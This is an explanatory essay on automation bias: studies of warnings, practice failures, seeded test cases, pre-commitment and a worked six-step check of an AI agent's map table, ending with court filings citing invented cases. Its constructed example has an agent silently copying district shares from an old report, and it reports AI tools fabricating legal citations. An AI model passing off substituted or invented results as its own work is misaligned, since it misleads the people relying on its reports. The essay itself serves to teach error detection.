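*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested a warning similar to those in commercial chatbots. In the study, 186 fourth-year medical students received three cases, each written to fit two diagnoses. After choosing one diagnosis, students read a message attributed to ChatGPT that supported the other. About half the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students switched diagnosis 15.9 per cent of the time with the warning and 15.3 per cent without it.

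The title claims more than this result supports. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so the advice was not clearly wrong, and the experiment measured how readily students defer rather than whether they catch errors. Students were already rejecting the advice about 85 per cent of the time, so a warning had little deference to reduce. Kıyak and colleagues similarly suggest that the students already gave ChatGPT so little credibility that further caution made no difference. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data are consistent with the warning halving the odds of a switch or more than doubling them.

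Across the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment they summarise, Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people LLM advice on logic puzzles and on estimating quantities from images, and tested three measures, including a permanent disclaimer. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, and in some conditions people became more confident after relying on the AI badly. This resembles course A in the earlier example, which taught people to be suspicious of AI outputs but not to tell good ones from bad.

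The review also describes an experiment by Spearing and colleagues on misinformation written by AI. Telling people in advance that AI was an unreliable source lowered their general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of the false claims they then read.

Blanchard and colleagues suggest a reason the findings are so mixed. People who doubt an answer may not check it, or may check it and miss the error. A general warning is meant to raise doubt, but most studies record only whether people ended up relying on the answer, so when a warning fails, researchers can't tell which step failed.

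More specific information looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues report that in three fields, when Cabrera and colleagues told users where an AI system tended to fail, the users got better at detecting errors and relied on the system more appropriately. An analyst could likewise be told that agents often leave a layer in degrees, so that she knows what to check. Watching the system fail may work better than reading about its failures, since Vicente and Matute cite some earlier studies in which a bad first impression made people less ready to follow AI advice.

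### What European law requires

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act requires both providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them at work, to teach their staff about AI. A planning office whose analysts work with an AI agent would normally be a deployer. The Act, as reproduced by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, defines AI literacy as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that let people make informed use of AI systems.

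Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. It began to apply on 2 February 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters' *EU guidance suggests firms may need to train clients and service providers* (2025). The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, replaced this requirement with a weaker duty.

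Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. They must consider these people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, the setting in which they will use the system, and the people it will affect. The European Union added that this does not require organisations to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

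Article 4 therefore does not require any measured skill. It sets no test, pass mark or minimum number of hours, and does not address whether staff should be able to find errors in a system's output. The European Commission has to publish practical examples of how to comply, and a board of national representatives must adopt recommendations that include common objectives. These could eventually describe particular skills, but they would not restore a duty to guarantee them. The Act has separate requirements for people who oversee high-risk systems, who, according to Linklaters, need appropriate training, authority and support.

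According to the preamble, lawmakers made the change because a strict duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy would not suit every kind of organisation and created an extra burden, particularly for smaller businesses. It would also have been hard to define "sufficient". The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, probably more than most employers would offer, and flawed advice still lowered their scores.

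An employer can comply with Article 4 without finding out whether its staff catch more errors. But the article leaves employers free to choose what they teach. Because it refers to the setting in which people use a system, a planning office has good grounds for spending training time on units, joins and out-of-date files instead of on how an LLM works.

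## Training with examples of the system failing

Someone who has read that AI systems make mistakes may never have seen a convincing one. Teachers can show learners such mistakes by letting them practise with a system that fails without warning, or by giving them a documented failure and asking them to work out what happened. The most detailed evidence on failures during practice comes from psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology, who tested engineering students on a simulated spacecraft.

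### Missed alarms on a simulated spacecraft

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), asked 24 students to look after a cabin's life-support system. Five subsystems kept conditions such as oxygen, pressure and temperature within target ranges, and occasionally a valve or sensor broke. An automated aid sounded an alarm when it detected a fault, then displayed a diagnosis and a list of repair steps. Students could check the aid by clicking tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had to record one reading every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared, which left them less time for checking.

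The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day they learned to use the aid, and the researchers warned them all that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. They then practiced on ten faults. The aid worked perfectly for half the students but gave the other half no alarm for two of the faults. Students recorded the faults they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback on their records after each round, so nobody could overlook the aid's failures.

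The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine, the 11th and the 12th correctly, gave no alarm for the 10th and 13th, and displayed a wrong diagnosis for the 14th. Students made an omission error if they did not react to a fault without an alarm before a reading left its target range, and a commission error if they ordered the repair for the wrong diagnosis. The researchers excluded one student for ignoring the instructions.

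| | Warned only | Warned, and met two missed alarms in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while no alarm was showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first silent fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Failed to notice the second silent fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about three-quarters | about three-quarters |

Both groups had received the warning, so it can't explain the gap at the first silent fault. The percentages represent eight of 10 students in one group and two of 11 in the other. That is too few to tell how large the benefit is, but a gap this wide would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

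By the second silent fault, the warned-only group had almost caught up. They seem to have learned much the same lesson from one failure during the test as the others had learned from the practice failures. General practice or an easier second fault could also explain their improvement, but the group trained with failures did no better on the second fault than on the first. With about ten students in each group, the similar percentages don't establish that the groups had become equally good.

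Even if one failure on the job teaches as much as a training session, an employer has two reasons to pay for the session. First, most of the students who were only warned missed the failure that taught them. Second, a neglected fault on the spacecraft soon pushed a reading out of range, where a student could see it, but a wrong map of park access may sit unnoticed in a council paper for years, in which case the analyst who approved it learns nothing.

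### Each failure teaches about its own kind

Experiencing missed alarms did not protect students from the wrong diagnosis. About 74 per cent followed it, with no difference between the groups. Missed alarms also did not make students check diagnoses more carefully, as both groups had checked about 60 per cent of the readings needed to verify the earlier ones. Careful checking evidently helped, since students who later rejected the wrong diagnosis had been checking 89 per cent of these readings, compared with 49 per cent among those who followed it.

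An earlier experiment in the same laboratory, also with 24 participants, reversed this arrangement by using wrong diagnoses as the practice failures. As Bahner and colleagues describe it, students who had met these failures checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only received a warning. But they did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. This second result came from an exploratory analysis, so the 2008 experiment was partly a test of whether it would hold up.

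Learning so narrowly may be reasonable. The students who had met missed alarms had seen the aid make 19 diagnoses, all correct, before it made a wrong one. Bahner and colleagues think it is desirable for people to be able to trust one function and doubt another, because they can then put their effort where the system is weak. The result conflicts with earlier research by Muir and Moray, who found that distrust of one function spread to others. Narrow learning becomes dangerous when a function fails so rarely that the learner has never seen it fail, so Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every automated function.

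A course can include a failure of each function when an aid has only two, but an AI agent that makes maps may choose among more than a hundred operations, too many to cover. It therefore matters whether learning from one failure carries over to others. These experiments don't settle that, because they compared only missed alarms with wrong diagnoses. An analyst who has once approved a buffer in the wrong unit may check all kinds of output more carefully afterwards, or she may only check buffers. Even if she checks everything, being more alert won't help her find a duplicated join if she has never heard of one. The Berlin students had spent hours diagnosing faults by hand, so a failure only had to make them use a skill they already had.

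Seeing a system visibly break down is probably poor practice for catching plausible errors. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* compared two failures of an aid in another process-control simulation: suddenly wrong advice and missing advice. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. An analyst whose agent has crashed many times has had little practice at spotting a wrong number in a tidy map.

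### One failure among many successes

A larger Berlin experiment examined how good and bad experiences combine. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) first reported it, and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) included it as the second of two experiments, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence here.

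The 88 students had to pass a test of manual fault-finding to take part. The researchers told all of them that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect, and that they should always cross-check its diagnoses. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. It was then right five times in a row for some, over half an hour, and 20 times in a row for others, over two hours. The other half had the same runs of correct diagnoses without the early failure. Then the aid gave everyone a wrong diagnosis, and the simulation stopped once each student accepted or rejected it.

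| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| All students | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

A single early system failure seems to have prevented about three-quarters of the commission errors. However, the comparison rests on 11 students, and the difference would not have been statistically significant if the groups had made eight and three errors instead of nine and two.

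The number of correct diagnoses in a row made no significant difference. Among students with no earlier failure, errors were less common after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. This does not fit well with the idea that people become steadily more careless with each correct result, although two hours may be too short for carelessness to develop.

Students also rated their trust in the aid before each half-hour block. Among those who had the long run, trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking hardly changed as their trust returned. They looked at 97.4 per cent of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92.0 per cent among students without the early failure, and the gap persisted through all four blocks. They did not take significantly longer to reach a decision. A manager relying on the trust ratings alone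 would have wrongly concluded that the lesson was wearing off.

The 5-point difference in checking looks too small to explain the difference in errors, and the researchers' analysis of the 11 mistakes suggests why. Six students had skipped at least one necessary reading. The other five had looked at everything they needed, but four of them got it wrong when the researchers asked what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, when it was actually much lower; a normal flow would have fitted the aid's diagnosis. The fifth student recalled the contrary evidence correctly but could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid anyway. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

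Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". They had noticed signs of it in their first experiment, where 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when it contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent the usual time. In the missed-alarm experiment, too, about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had viewed all the information that disproved it.

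A log showing that an analyst opened every layer is therefore weak evidence that she checked the map. Her own measurement of the distance from the park to the edge of its buffer would be better evidence, if she were asked for it before seeing the distance the agent reported using.

### Whether training can prevent automation bias

These results seem to contradict *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review mentioned earlier, which Manzey co-wrote. According to its abstract, automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

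Part of the disagreement is about the word "prevented". Practising with failures reduced errors in Berlin but did not eliminate them. Two of 11 students still overlooked each silent fault, and two of 44 still followed a second wrong diagnosis. In the missed-alarm experiment, commission errors did not fall at all. The group that was only warned performed poorly, which also supports the review's statement about instructions. According to the review, simple practice does not overcome complacency either, and that group's training was roughly simple practice with a reliable aid.

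But the Berlin results count against the sentence if it means that no training makes a difference. Manzey doesn't seem to have read it that way. In 2012, he and his colleagues suggested exposing operators to failures during training, and they cited the review in support. Taken together, the review and the Berlin results probably mean that ordinary training leaves the bias in place, while practice failures can reduce it for the kind of failure people have met.

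The evidence for that reduction is still narrow. The three experiments that compared practice failures with a warning involved about 135 people, nearly all of them students, in one laboratory with one family of simulators. Verifying most diagnoses took two to four clicks. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, when a check also required students to intervene in the system and watch the effect, those using the most automated aid tended to skip that step, and many map checks take more work than that.

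Professionals may also respond differently because they have more good experience with automation to overcome. Those who have worked with reliable systems for years have seen few failures like the ones that taught the Berlin students to check. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a philosophical paper, cites a finding that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

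### Seeing errors can put people off good outputs

Learners who have seen a system fail may also start rejecting its correct outputs. The Berlin students could check a diagnosis they doubted by clicking on a few readings. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) studied people who could only decide whether to use a tool.

In their experiment, 577 American adults watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written prompts. Depending on the group, it failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then looked at new diagrams and bid for the chance to have the tool attempt each one from a prompt of their own, with a reward of $0.50 for a success. The price was set at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. This method gives people no reason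 to understate or exaggerate what the chance is worth to them.

The middle column of the table is the $0.50 reward multiplied by the success rate that participants had watched.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Expected reward at that success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

People who had seen more failures sensibly bid less, but the average bid fell by only six cents from the first row to the last, while the expected reward fell by 20. Bids were furthest below the expected reward for the best tool. Someone who would pay at most $0.27 for a chance worth $0.45 will pass up many uses worth the price.

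Unjustified rejection may not explain the whole shortfall. Participants now had to write the prompts themselves and may have doubted their ability to do it well, and cautious people bid low on any gamble. Every group had also seen at least one failure, so the experiment can't show how much the first one lowers bids. Anthis and colleagues do cite earlier research in which people abandoned simple algorithms after minor mistakes and judged them more harshly than human advisers.

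The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones. Average bids were $0.23 after simple failures and $0.25 after complex ones, and the difference was not significant. An exploratory analysis found the expected effect among people who rarely or never read about AI, but only in the groups that saw five failures. An ideal learner would have bid less only for the kind of diagram the system had failed on. The averages combine bids for simple and complex diagrams, so we can't tell from them whether anyone did this.

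No participant in this experiment had to find an error, so it doesn't show whether seeing failures helps people tell correct outputs from wrong ones. It does suggest that seeing a tool fail makes people less willing to use it, even when they can't check it. When teachers show students a bad map, they should therefore also show the check that reveals the error, and then have students apply that check to correct maps.

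### Keeping the lesson alive at work

Students in the missed-alarm experiment trained and took the test on the same day. In the experiment with 88 students, the effect of one failure lasted through a two-hour session, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that experience with a real system builds up over months and years. An employer therefore can't tell from these results whether experiencing a failure will still affect how someone checks a map months later.

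Airport security repeats this kind of training on the job. Software inserts the image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and after the screener has decided, a message reveals that it was a test. Screeners therefore see many more threats than passengers actually bring, and the employer gets a running hit rate for each screener. Screening differs from checking an AI system because the screener may have no automated advice to resist, but both involve looking for something that almost never appears.

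An office could insert test maps in the same way. The reviewer in the earlier example, who flags 70 per cent of wrong outputs and 10 per cent of right ones, catches 14 errors and raises 98 false alarms when 20 of her 1,000 outputs are wrong. Suppose her manager mixes in another 50 maps with seeded errors and she performs the same on those.

| | Without test maps | With 50 test maps |
|---|---|---|
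| Errors caught | 14 | 49, including 35 tests |
| Time between catches, at 15 minutes per review | 18 hours | 5.4 hours |
| Share of flags that are right | 13% | 33% |
| Reviewing time | 250 hours | 262.5 hours |

The test maps add 5 per cent to her reviewing time, but she finds an error about three times as often and learns which test maps she missed. Nobody would normally tell her about the real errors she missed. Her manager can also estimate her hit rate, although with 50 tests the margin is about 13 percentage points either way.

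She would not necessarily catch more of the 20 real errors. She might only become readier to flag maps because errors now seem common, and false alarms would then rise too. The manager should therefore record how often she flags ordinary maps before and after the tests begin. The Berlin results also suggest that the test maps should contain different kinds of error. After fifty maps with buffers in degrees, she could be good at spotting buffer errors but still overlook a park file that is ten years old. Someone must also make sure that the test maps never reach the council, which is harder in a planning office than at an airport, where a false bomb exists only on the screener's monitor.

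### Investigating a failure afterwards

Teaching with a documented failure costs less than using a simulator, and it can cover causes that a person working alone at a screen would never encounter. Kahn and colleagues group their cases by whether they show the influence of the user, the technical design or the organisation, and draw lessons from each. For the user group, they use the car maker Tesla to examine how familiar people are with a technology and how confident they are in themselves and in the system. The Patriot case, discussed earlier, belongs to the organisational group because the Army's rules and drills shaped what its crews did.

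The Patriot case also shows that experience of failures may not be enough. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, investigators found that operators went along with the system's classification of aircraft as threats although they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. They may have treated the faulty displays as separate from the classification, much as the Berlin students separated alarms from diagnoses. But they also had very little time and believed they might be under attack, so we can't tell from this case which explanation is right.

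Learners who investigate a case don't experience accepting a wrong result themselves, as they can when a system fails during practice. They know from the start that something went wrong, which tends to make the error look obvious. The Berlin experiments compared students who had experienced a failure with students who had only been told that failures occur. Someone who reads a detailed case falls between the two. If people change their behaviour because the failure surprised them, reading a case may do little more than a warning. But a case might work as well as a simulator if people mainly need to know what a failure looks like, and it might cover many more kinds of failure in an afternoon. A trial could distinguish between these explanations by giving one group a warning, one a written case and one the same failure during practice, then testing all three on that failure and on a different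 one.

Until someone has run such a trial, a teacher can restore some of the surprise by not announcing the failure. The magazine map of North Korean missile ranges would work well. Students could receive it among several other maps and decide which ones they would publish. The teacher would reveal only afterwards that the circles were wrong, and ask how anyone could have known. The students might think of comparing the width of the circles with the Earth's circumference, and then try the same comparison on the other maps. Most of the other maps should be correct, because students who expect every map to be wrong can reject the missile map without noticing its error.

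## Teaching people to inspect results

Students who compare the missile circles with the Earth's circumference are already inspecting a result. A course can build that comparison into a routine by teaching them which checks to make on the next map, in what order, and what each check can reveal.

An analyst can inspect an agent's work by checking the output, checking the steps or producing her own answer. Checking the output means looking for things that can't be true of the finished table, such as a missing district. This is quick but misses errors that look normal. Checking the steps means reading the program and its settings, which can reveal a wrong unit that leaves no trace in the table. This isn't always enough either, because some failed runs in GISAgentBench had every required operation in a valid order. Producing her own answer, at least for part of the problem, takes the most work,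 but the agent can't influence her answer if she produces it before looking at the agent's.

### One inspection from start to finish

In a constructed example, a regional planning authority at about 52 degrees north wants to know how much of each of its 1,000 districts lies within 400 metres of a public park. An agent returns a table with each district's code, its area, the area near a park and the share near a park. The shares run from 3 to 96 per cent. The analyst makes six checks and has the agent correct each error before she goes on.

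1. She checks the units and the CRS. The program used Web Mercator, so its "400-metre" zones reach only about 246 metres. This check comes first because a wrong unit distorts every distance and area she will look at later. It would also expose a buffer in degrees, but not a correctly drawn buffer of the wrong width.
2. She counts the rows. There are 1,000, as there should be, but only 997 different district codes, because three districts appear twice and three are missing. Counting codes as well as rows exposes failed and duplicated matches. It reveals nothing about the values in the rows.
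3. She compares a total with a known figure. The district areas add up to 8,240 square kilometres, but the statistics office gives the region's land area as 8,000. The extra 240 lie along the coast, where the outlines of 40 districts run out into the sea. One of these districts has 6 square kilometres of land, half of it near a park. The file adds 6 square kilometres of water, so the district's share comes out at 25 per cent instead of 50. Totals expose errors that all push the same way and miss those that cancel out.
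4. She measures one feature by hand. She picks a district of 4 square kilometres with two parks close together. The zone around each park covers 0.9 square kilometres of the district, and the zones overlap by 0.3, so together they cover 1.5 square kilometres, or 38 per cent. The table gives 45 per cent, because the program added the zones without merging them. A district with a single park would have passed this check, so she has to choose a case where the method could fail.
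5. She looks at a place she knows. Her home district has a share of 71 per cent, which surprises her. The largest "park" there turns out to be a members-only golf course, and the file contains dozens of others. Local knowledge exposes wrong categories and missing or closed parks, but only in the places she knows.
6. She reruns the analysis with one assumption changed, using 500 metres instead of 400. Every share between 0 and 100 should rise, but 25 don't change at all. The program had failed to process those districts' outlines and had copied their shares from an old report. The rerun also shows how much the conclusion depends on the distance. At 400 metres, 310 districts miss the authority's target of 30 per cent, and at 500 metres only 190 do.

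Several errors could pass all six checks. For example, an analyst who has never been to a town could miss that its park records are out of date, because its district areas would still be correct and its shares would still rise with the distance. Calculating one of its districts by hand wouldn't reveal the error, because she would use the same park file. She would need to ask where the data came from.

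Using this routine, she would also miss a railway line that turns a 400-metre distance into a two-kilometre walk, unless she chose walking routes as the assumption to change. The routine can't stop someone from writing that 38 per cent of a district's residents live near a park when the figure is the share of its land near one.

Isolated errors are hard to find by sampling. If 20 of the 1,000 rows contain unrelated mistakes, checking one random row by hand has a 2 per cent chance of finding a mistake. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, she would need to check about 140 rows, which would take nearly 12 hours at five minutes each. Counts, totals and reruns are more efficient because they test every row at once.

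These six steps are an illustration that an office would need to adapt to its own work. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), researchers gave analysts AI-generated analyses of realistic questions and watched them work. The analysts often made quick sanity checks on the data. To verify how the AI had grouped the data, they had to understand operations such as sums, averages and counts. With the overlapping parks, for example, someone who doesn't know that a plain sum counts the overlap twice has no reason to pick that district. The study recommends trying AI on low-stakes work first, such as drafting reports, and keeping track of which parts of an analysis came from the AI.

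### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Attempts to get people to rely on AI appropriately have had mixed results in experiments. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, these attempts helped in seven cases, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six.

One such attempt is to make people answer before they see the advice. Everyone in the intensive care and radiography studies did this, so those studies had nothing to compare it with. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) included that comparison. Its 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals and tried to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

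Each participant worked under two of several conditions. In some, they saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. In others, they faced an obstacle, which the researchers call a "cognitive forcing function". They had to either answer first and then have the chance to revise, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. Another condition had no AI. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

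| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice behind an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The obstacles made people less likely to follow wrong advice and more than tripled their correct answers on questions where the AI was wrong. People working without the AI still did far better on those questions, and the obstacles did not raise overall accuracy. Judging by the averages, when the AI was right, people who faced an obstacle were correct about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for people who saw its advice immediately.

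If each rejected suggestion counts as a flag, d' is about 0.2 without an obstacle and 0.5 with one. This rough calculation from averages suggests that the obstacles made people better at telling wrong suggestions from right ones, not just more suspicious, though a d' of 0.5 is still low.

These figures combine all three obstacles, which did not differ significantly, so answering first may have worked no better than waiting 30 seconds. The experiment supports making people pause and think, but it doesn't show that writing down an estimate in particular helps.

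Participants found the versions with obstacles more complex. They tended to do worse on the misleading questions when they liked and trusted the system more, so an office that picks software by staff satisfaction could end up with the version that helps staff catch fewer errors. Buçinca and colleagues were concerned that obstacles mainly help people who enjoy effortful thinking. Only those people improved significantly when both choices had to be right, but people who enjoy such thinking less improved almost as much at picking the ingredient to remove.

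Answering first also has a drawback that this experiment did not measure. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments, including one by Cabitza and colleagues with radiologists and cardiologists. Showing the doctors the AI's advice first made their diagnoses more accurate overall, but it also made wrong advice more influential. Doctors who answered first tended to stick to their own answer if the AI disagreed, and to trust the AI too much afterwards if it agreed. An analyst whose estimates for three districts match the agent's table should therefore remember that she has not tested the other 997.

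Time matters as well. The same review describes an experiment by Cao and colleagues with 40 people, who relied more on their own judgement when they had longer to look at the problem before seeing the AI's suggestion. The suggestion influenced them more when they had to make their final decision quickly. An analyst who opens the table ten minutes before a meeting has little time to study the problem or to decide, and so is likely to rely more on the AI.

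### Telling people where the system fails

Inspecting a result takes less effort if the analyst knows where to look. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested short messages about where an AI tends to fail, such as "the model confuses these two classes 80% of the time". They recruited 225 people online and assigned each person to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Within each task, a third of the participants worked without AI, a third had AI predictions, and a third had predictions plus the messages.

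Each participant judged 30 items. The simulated AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items but on only 3 of the 10 items from two weak categories. In the satellite task, it tended to confuse clouds with glaciers and meadows with golf courses. The messages appeared only on the 10 weak items. The researchers told participants that the AI was 90 per cent accurate, although its accuracy was 73 per cent.

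People who saw the messages scored about 14 percentage points higher than those without AI on reviews and 8 points higher on birds. The difference was not significant on satellite images, where people without AI already scored about 90 per cent. But people who saw the messages were not significantly more accurate overall in any task than those who saw the same predictions without them. The experiment therefore does not fully support Blanchard and colleagues' claim that the messages improved error-checking in all three fields.

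The messages helped most clearly with two species of woodpecker. People could tell the two apart without help, did significantly worse when they saw the AI's predictions, and recovered when a message warned them about that pair. The messages did not help with the suspicious kinds of review. The AI was wrong about four in five reviews with many exclamation marks, and there were only two possible answers, so participants could have scored 80 per cent on those reviews by always choosing the opposite of the AI's answer. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants didn't know whether to override the AI.

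A warning about a weakness therefore seems to work best when the reader can do the check it requires. "Agents often count overlapping zones twice" would help an analyst who can measure an overlap, but an analyst who can't would also need to be taught the method. A small experiment by Dikmen and Burns, in which 40 students judged loans, is consistent with this. Romeo and Conti report that giving non-experts knowledge about lending made them rely less on the AI's wrong predictions.

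### Lessons on when to rely on the AI

A course can teach the weak spots beforehand instead of showing messages during the work. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) built such lessons automatically. Their algorithm compared people's decisions with the AI's and searched for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little. An LLM then described each group in words, for example as an uncongested highway at night.

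Each lesson covered one group of cases. The learner answered an example with the AI's help and found out whether she and the AI were right. She then read a description of the group, saw how accurate the AI and people were on it, and looked through more examples. At the end she repeated the lessons she had got wrong.

Telling learners where the AI does well or badly seems worthwhile. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, learners had to describe these patterns for themselves. Only half did so accurately, and that half performed significantly better.

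The new experiments had about 50 people in each group. The two tasks were deciding whether a blurred road photograph contained a traffic light and answering multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Some participants also saw on-screen recommendations to use or ignore the AI. Everyone, including the comparison group, first read a summary of the AI's accuracy, so the experiments measured what the lessons added to that summary. The times are averages per item.

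| | Traffic lights: correct | Time | Exam questions: correct | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | – | 72.9% | – |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 5.4 s | 52.8% | 30.6 s |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 7.8 s | 75.0% | 23.6 s |
| With AI and on-screen recommendations | 81.4% | 8.7 s | 69.8% | 29.5 s |
| With AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 5.9 s | 74.4% | 21.0 s |
| With AI, after lessons, plus recommendations | 79.9% | 7.6 s | 73.7% | 22.9 s |

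On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points over AI help alone, a statistically significant gain. With simpler lessons that left out the descriptions, accuracy was 80.4 per cent. That is too close to the 82.6 per cent with the full lessons to show that the descriptions made the difference, and part of the gain could come from practice with feedback.

The lessons had no effect on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that participants had little to gain from overruling the AI because it was much better than they were, and that GPT-3.5's output often indicated when an answer was uncertain. Both explanations depend on the system used. Newer models answer exam questions much more accurately, which leaves even less to gain from overruling them. Lessons about one version of a system may also be wrong about the next, so an office would have to update them.

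The lessons worked after the teaching had ended, when nothing on the screen reminded people of it. The obstacles in the meal experiment and the messages in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment were present throughout, so their effects may depend on the software. People who saw the messages showed signs of learning, as their accuracy rose over the 30 items by roughly 18 points on reviews and 9 on birds. But nobody removed the messages to see whether the improvement would last. The lessons' effect also had to last only from the teaching to the test of 20 photographs that followed.

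Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which prompts at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about thinking errors. In the traffic-light task, on-screen recommendations added no benefit beyond the lessons. These findings are compatible because the medical prompts made people think, while the recommendations gave them instructions. An office could reasonably teach the agent's weak spots in a course but build prompts to think into its software, for example with a form where analysts enter their own estimate before seeing the table.

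### Whether checking cancels the time saved

The main objection is that checking takes time, which automation is meant to save. An analyst who has to redo the agent's work to trust it might as well have done the work herself.

On the traffic-light task, AI help made people 44 per cent slower and no more accurate. On the exam questions, it made them 23 per cent faster and much more accurate. On both tasks, people who had taken the lessons were faster than those with AI help alone, perhaps because they no longer deliberated over every item. These times cover the whole decision but not the lessons. Both tasks take only seconds, so the times are a poor guide to how long it takes to inspect a table.

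Most of the time needed to inspect a large table does not depend on its size. Counting codes or comparing a total takes about as long for 1,000 districts as for 40, whereas a radiographer has to look at every X-ray. Suppose the agent takes 10 minutes, the six checks take an hour, and corrections and repeated checks take two more. If the table would take 15 hours by hand, the analyst still saves nearly 12 hours. But if a colleague wants the figure for a single district, which the analyst could work out by hand in 45 minutes, the full routine would take longer than the calculation. She should do the calculation herself or make only the checks that matter most for that figure.

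Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations from the AI are often not enough to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. In one experiment they describe, heatmaps made radiologists more accurate only when the AI was right. In another, with 1,403 people choosing job candidates, complex explanations added mental effort and did not protect people from wrong advice. In a maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations did reduce over-reliance when they made checking easier, which happened when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. Blanchard and colleagues similarly distinguish cited sources, which make an answer easier to check, from explanations, which may only make it feel complete.

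Romeo and Conti are more hopeful about getting people to check results. They rely partly on an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues in which 93 people selected job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who examined the recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions, although careful people may both check more and decide better. Telling participants about possible errors made them check more, but stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect. A manager who responds to a faulty map by reminding staff that they are accountable may therefore change very little.

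People in that experiment also checked less when the dashboard combined everything into a single score, although their decisions were no worse. Leaving out detail would do more harm in the park table. If the agent returned only the final shares, without each district's area and the area near a park, the analyst could not add up the areas and would find it harder to see why her hand calculation differed from the agent's result. Asking for those two columns in the original request takes no extra work and makes the inspection quicker.

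## Teaching people to check where results come from

All six inspection checks can miss the out-of-date park records, so to catch them the analyst has to find out who made the park file and when. The equivalent check for a written report is to open the sources it cites. In several cases from 2025 and 2026, lawyers, consultants and officials passed on documents without opening the sources.

### Invented sources in court filings and government reports

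In February 2025, a solicitor for the London borough of Haringey told his opponents that he could not find five of the cases they had cited in a homelessness dispute. None of the five existed, though one had the reference number of a real judgment about a charity's business rates. According to the High Court's judgment in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a trainee barrister had written the argument, and the law centre that instructed her did not normally check barristers' citations. She also drafted the law centre's reply, which referred to "cosmetic errors". She denied using AI, and the court did not establish where the cases came from.

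The same judgment deals with an £89.4 million claim against Qatar National Bank, in which AI use is not in doubt. The claimant had researched the law with AI tools and other online sources, and his solicitor relied on the results without checking them. A court assistant checked 45 citations and found that 18 of the cases did not exist. Many of the real ones did not contain the passages quoted from them or did not support the argument. One invented decision was attributed to the judge who was dealing with the application.

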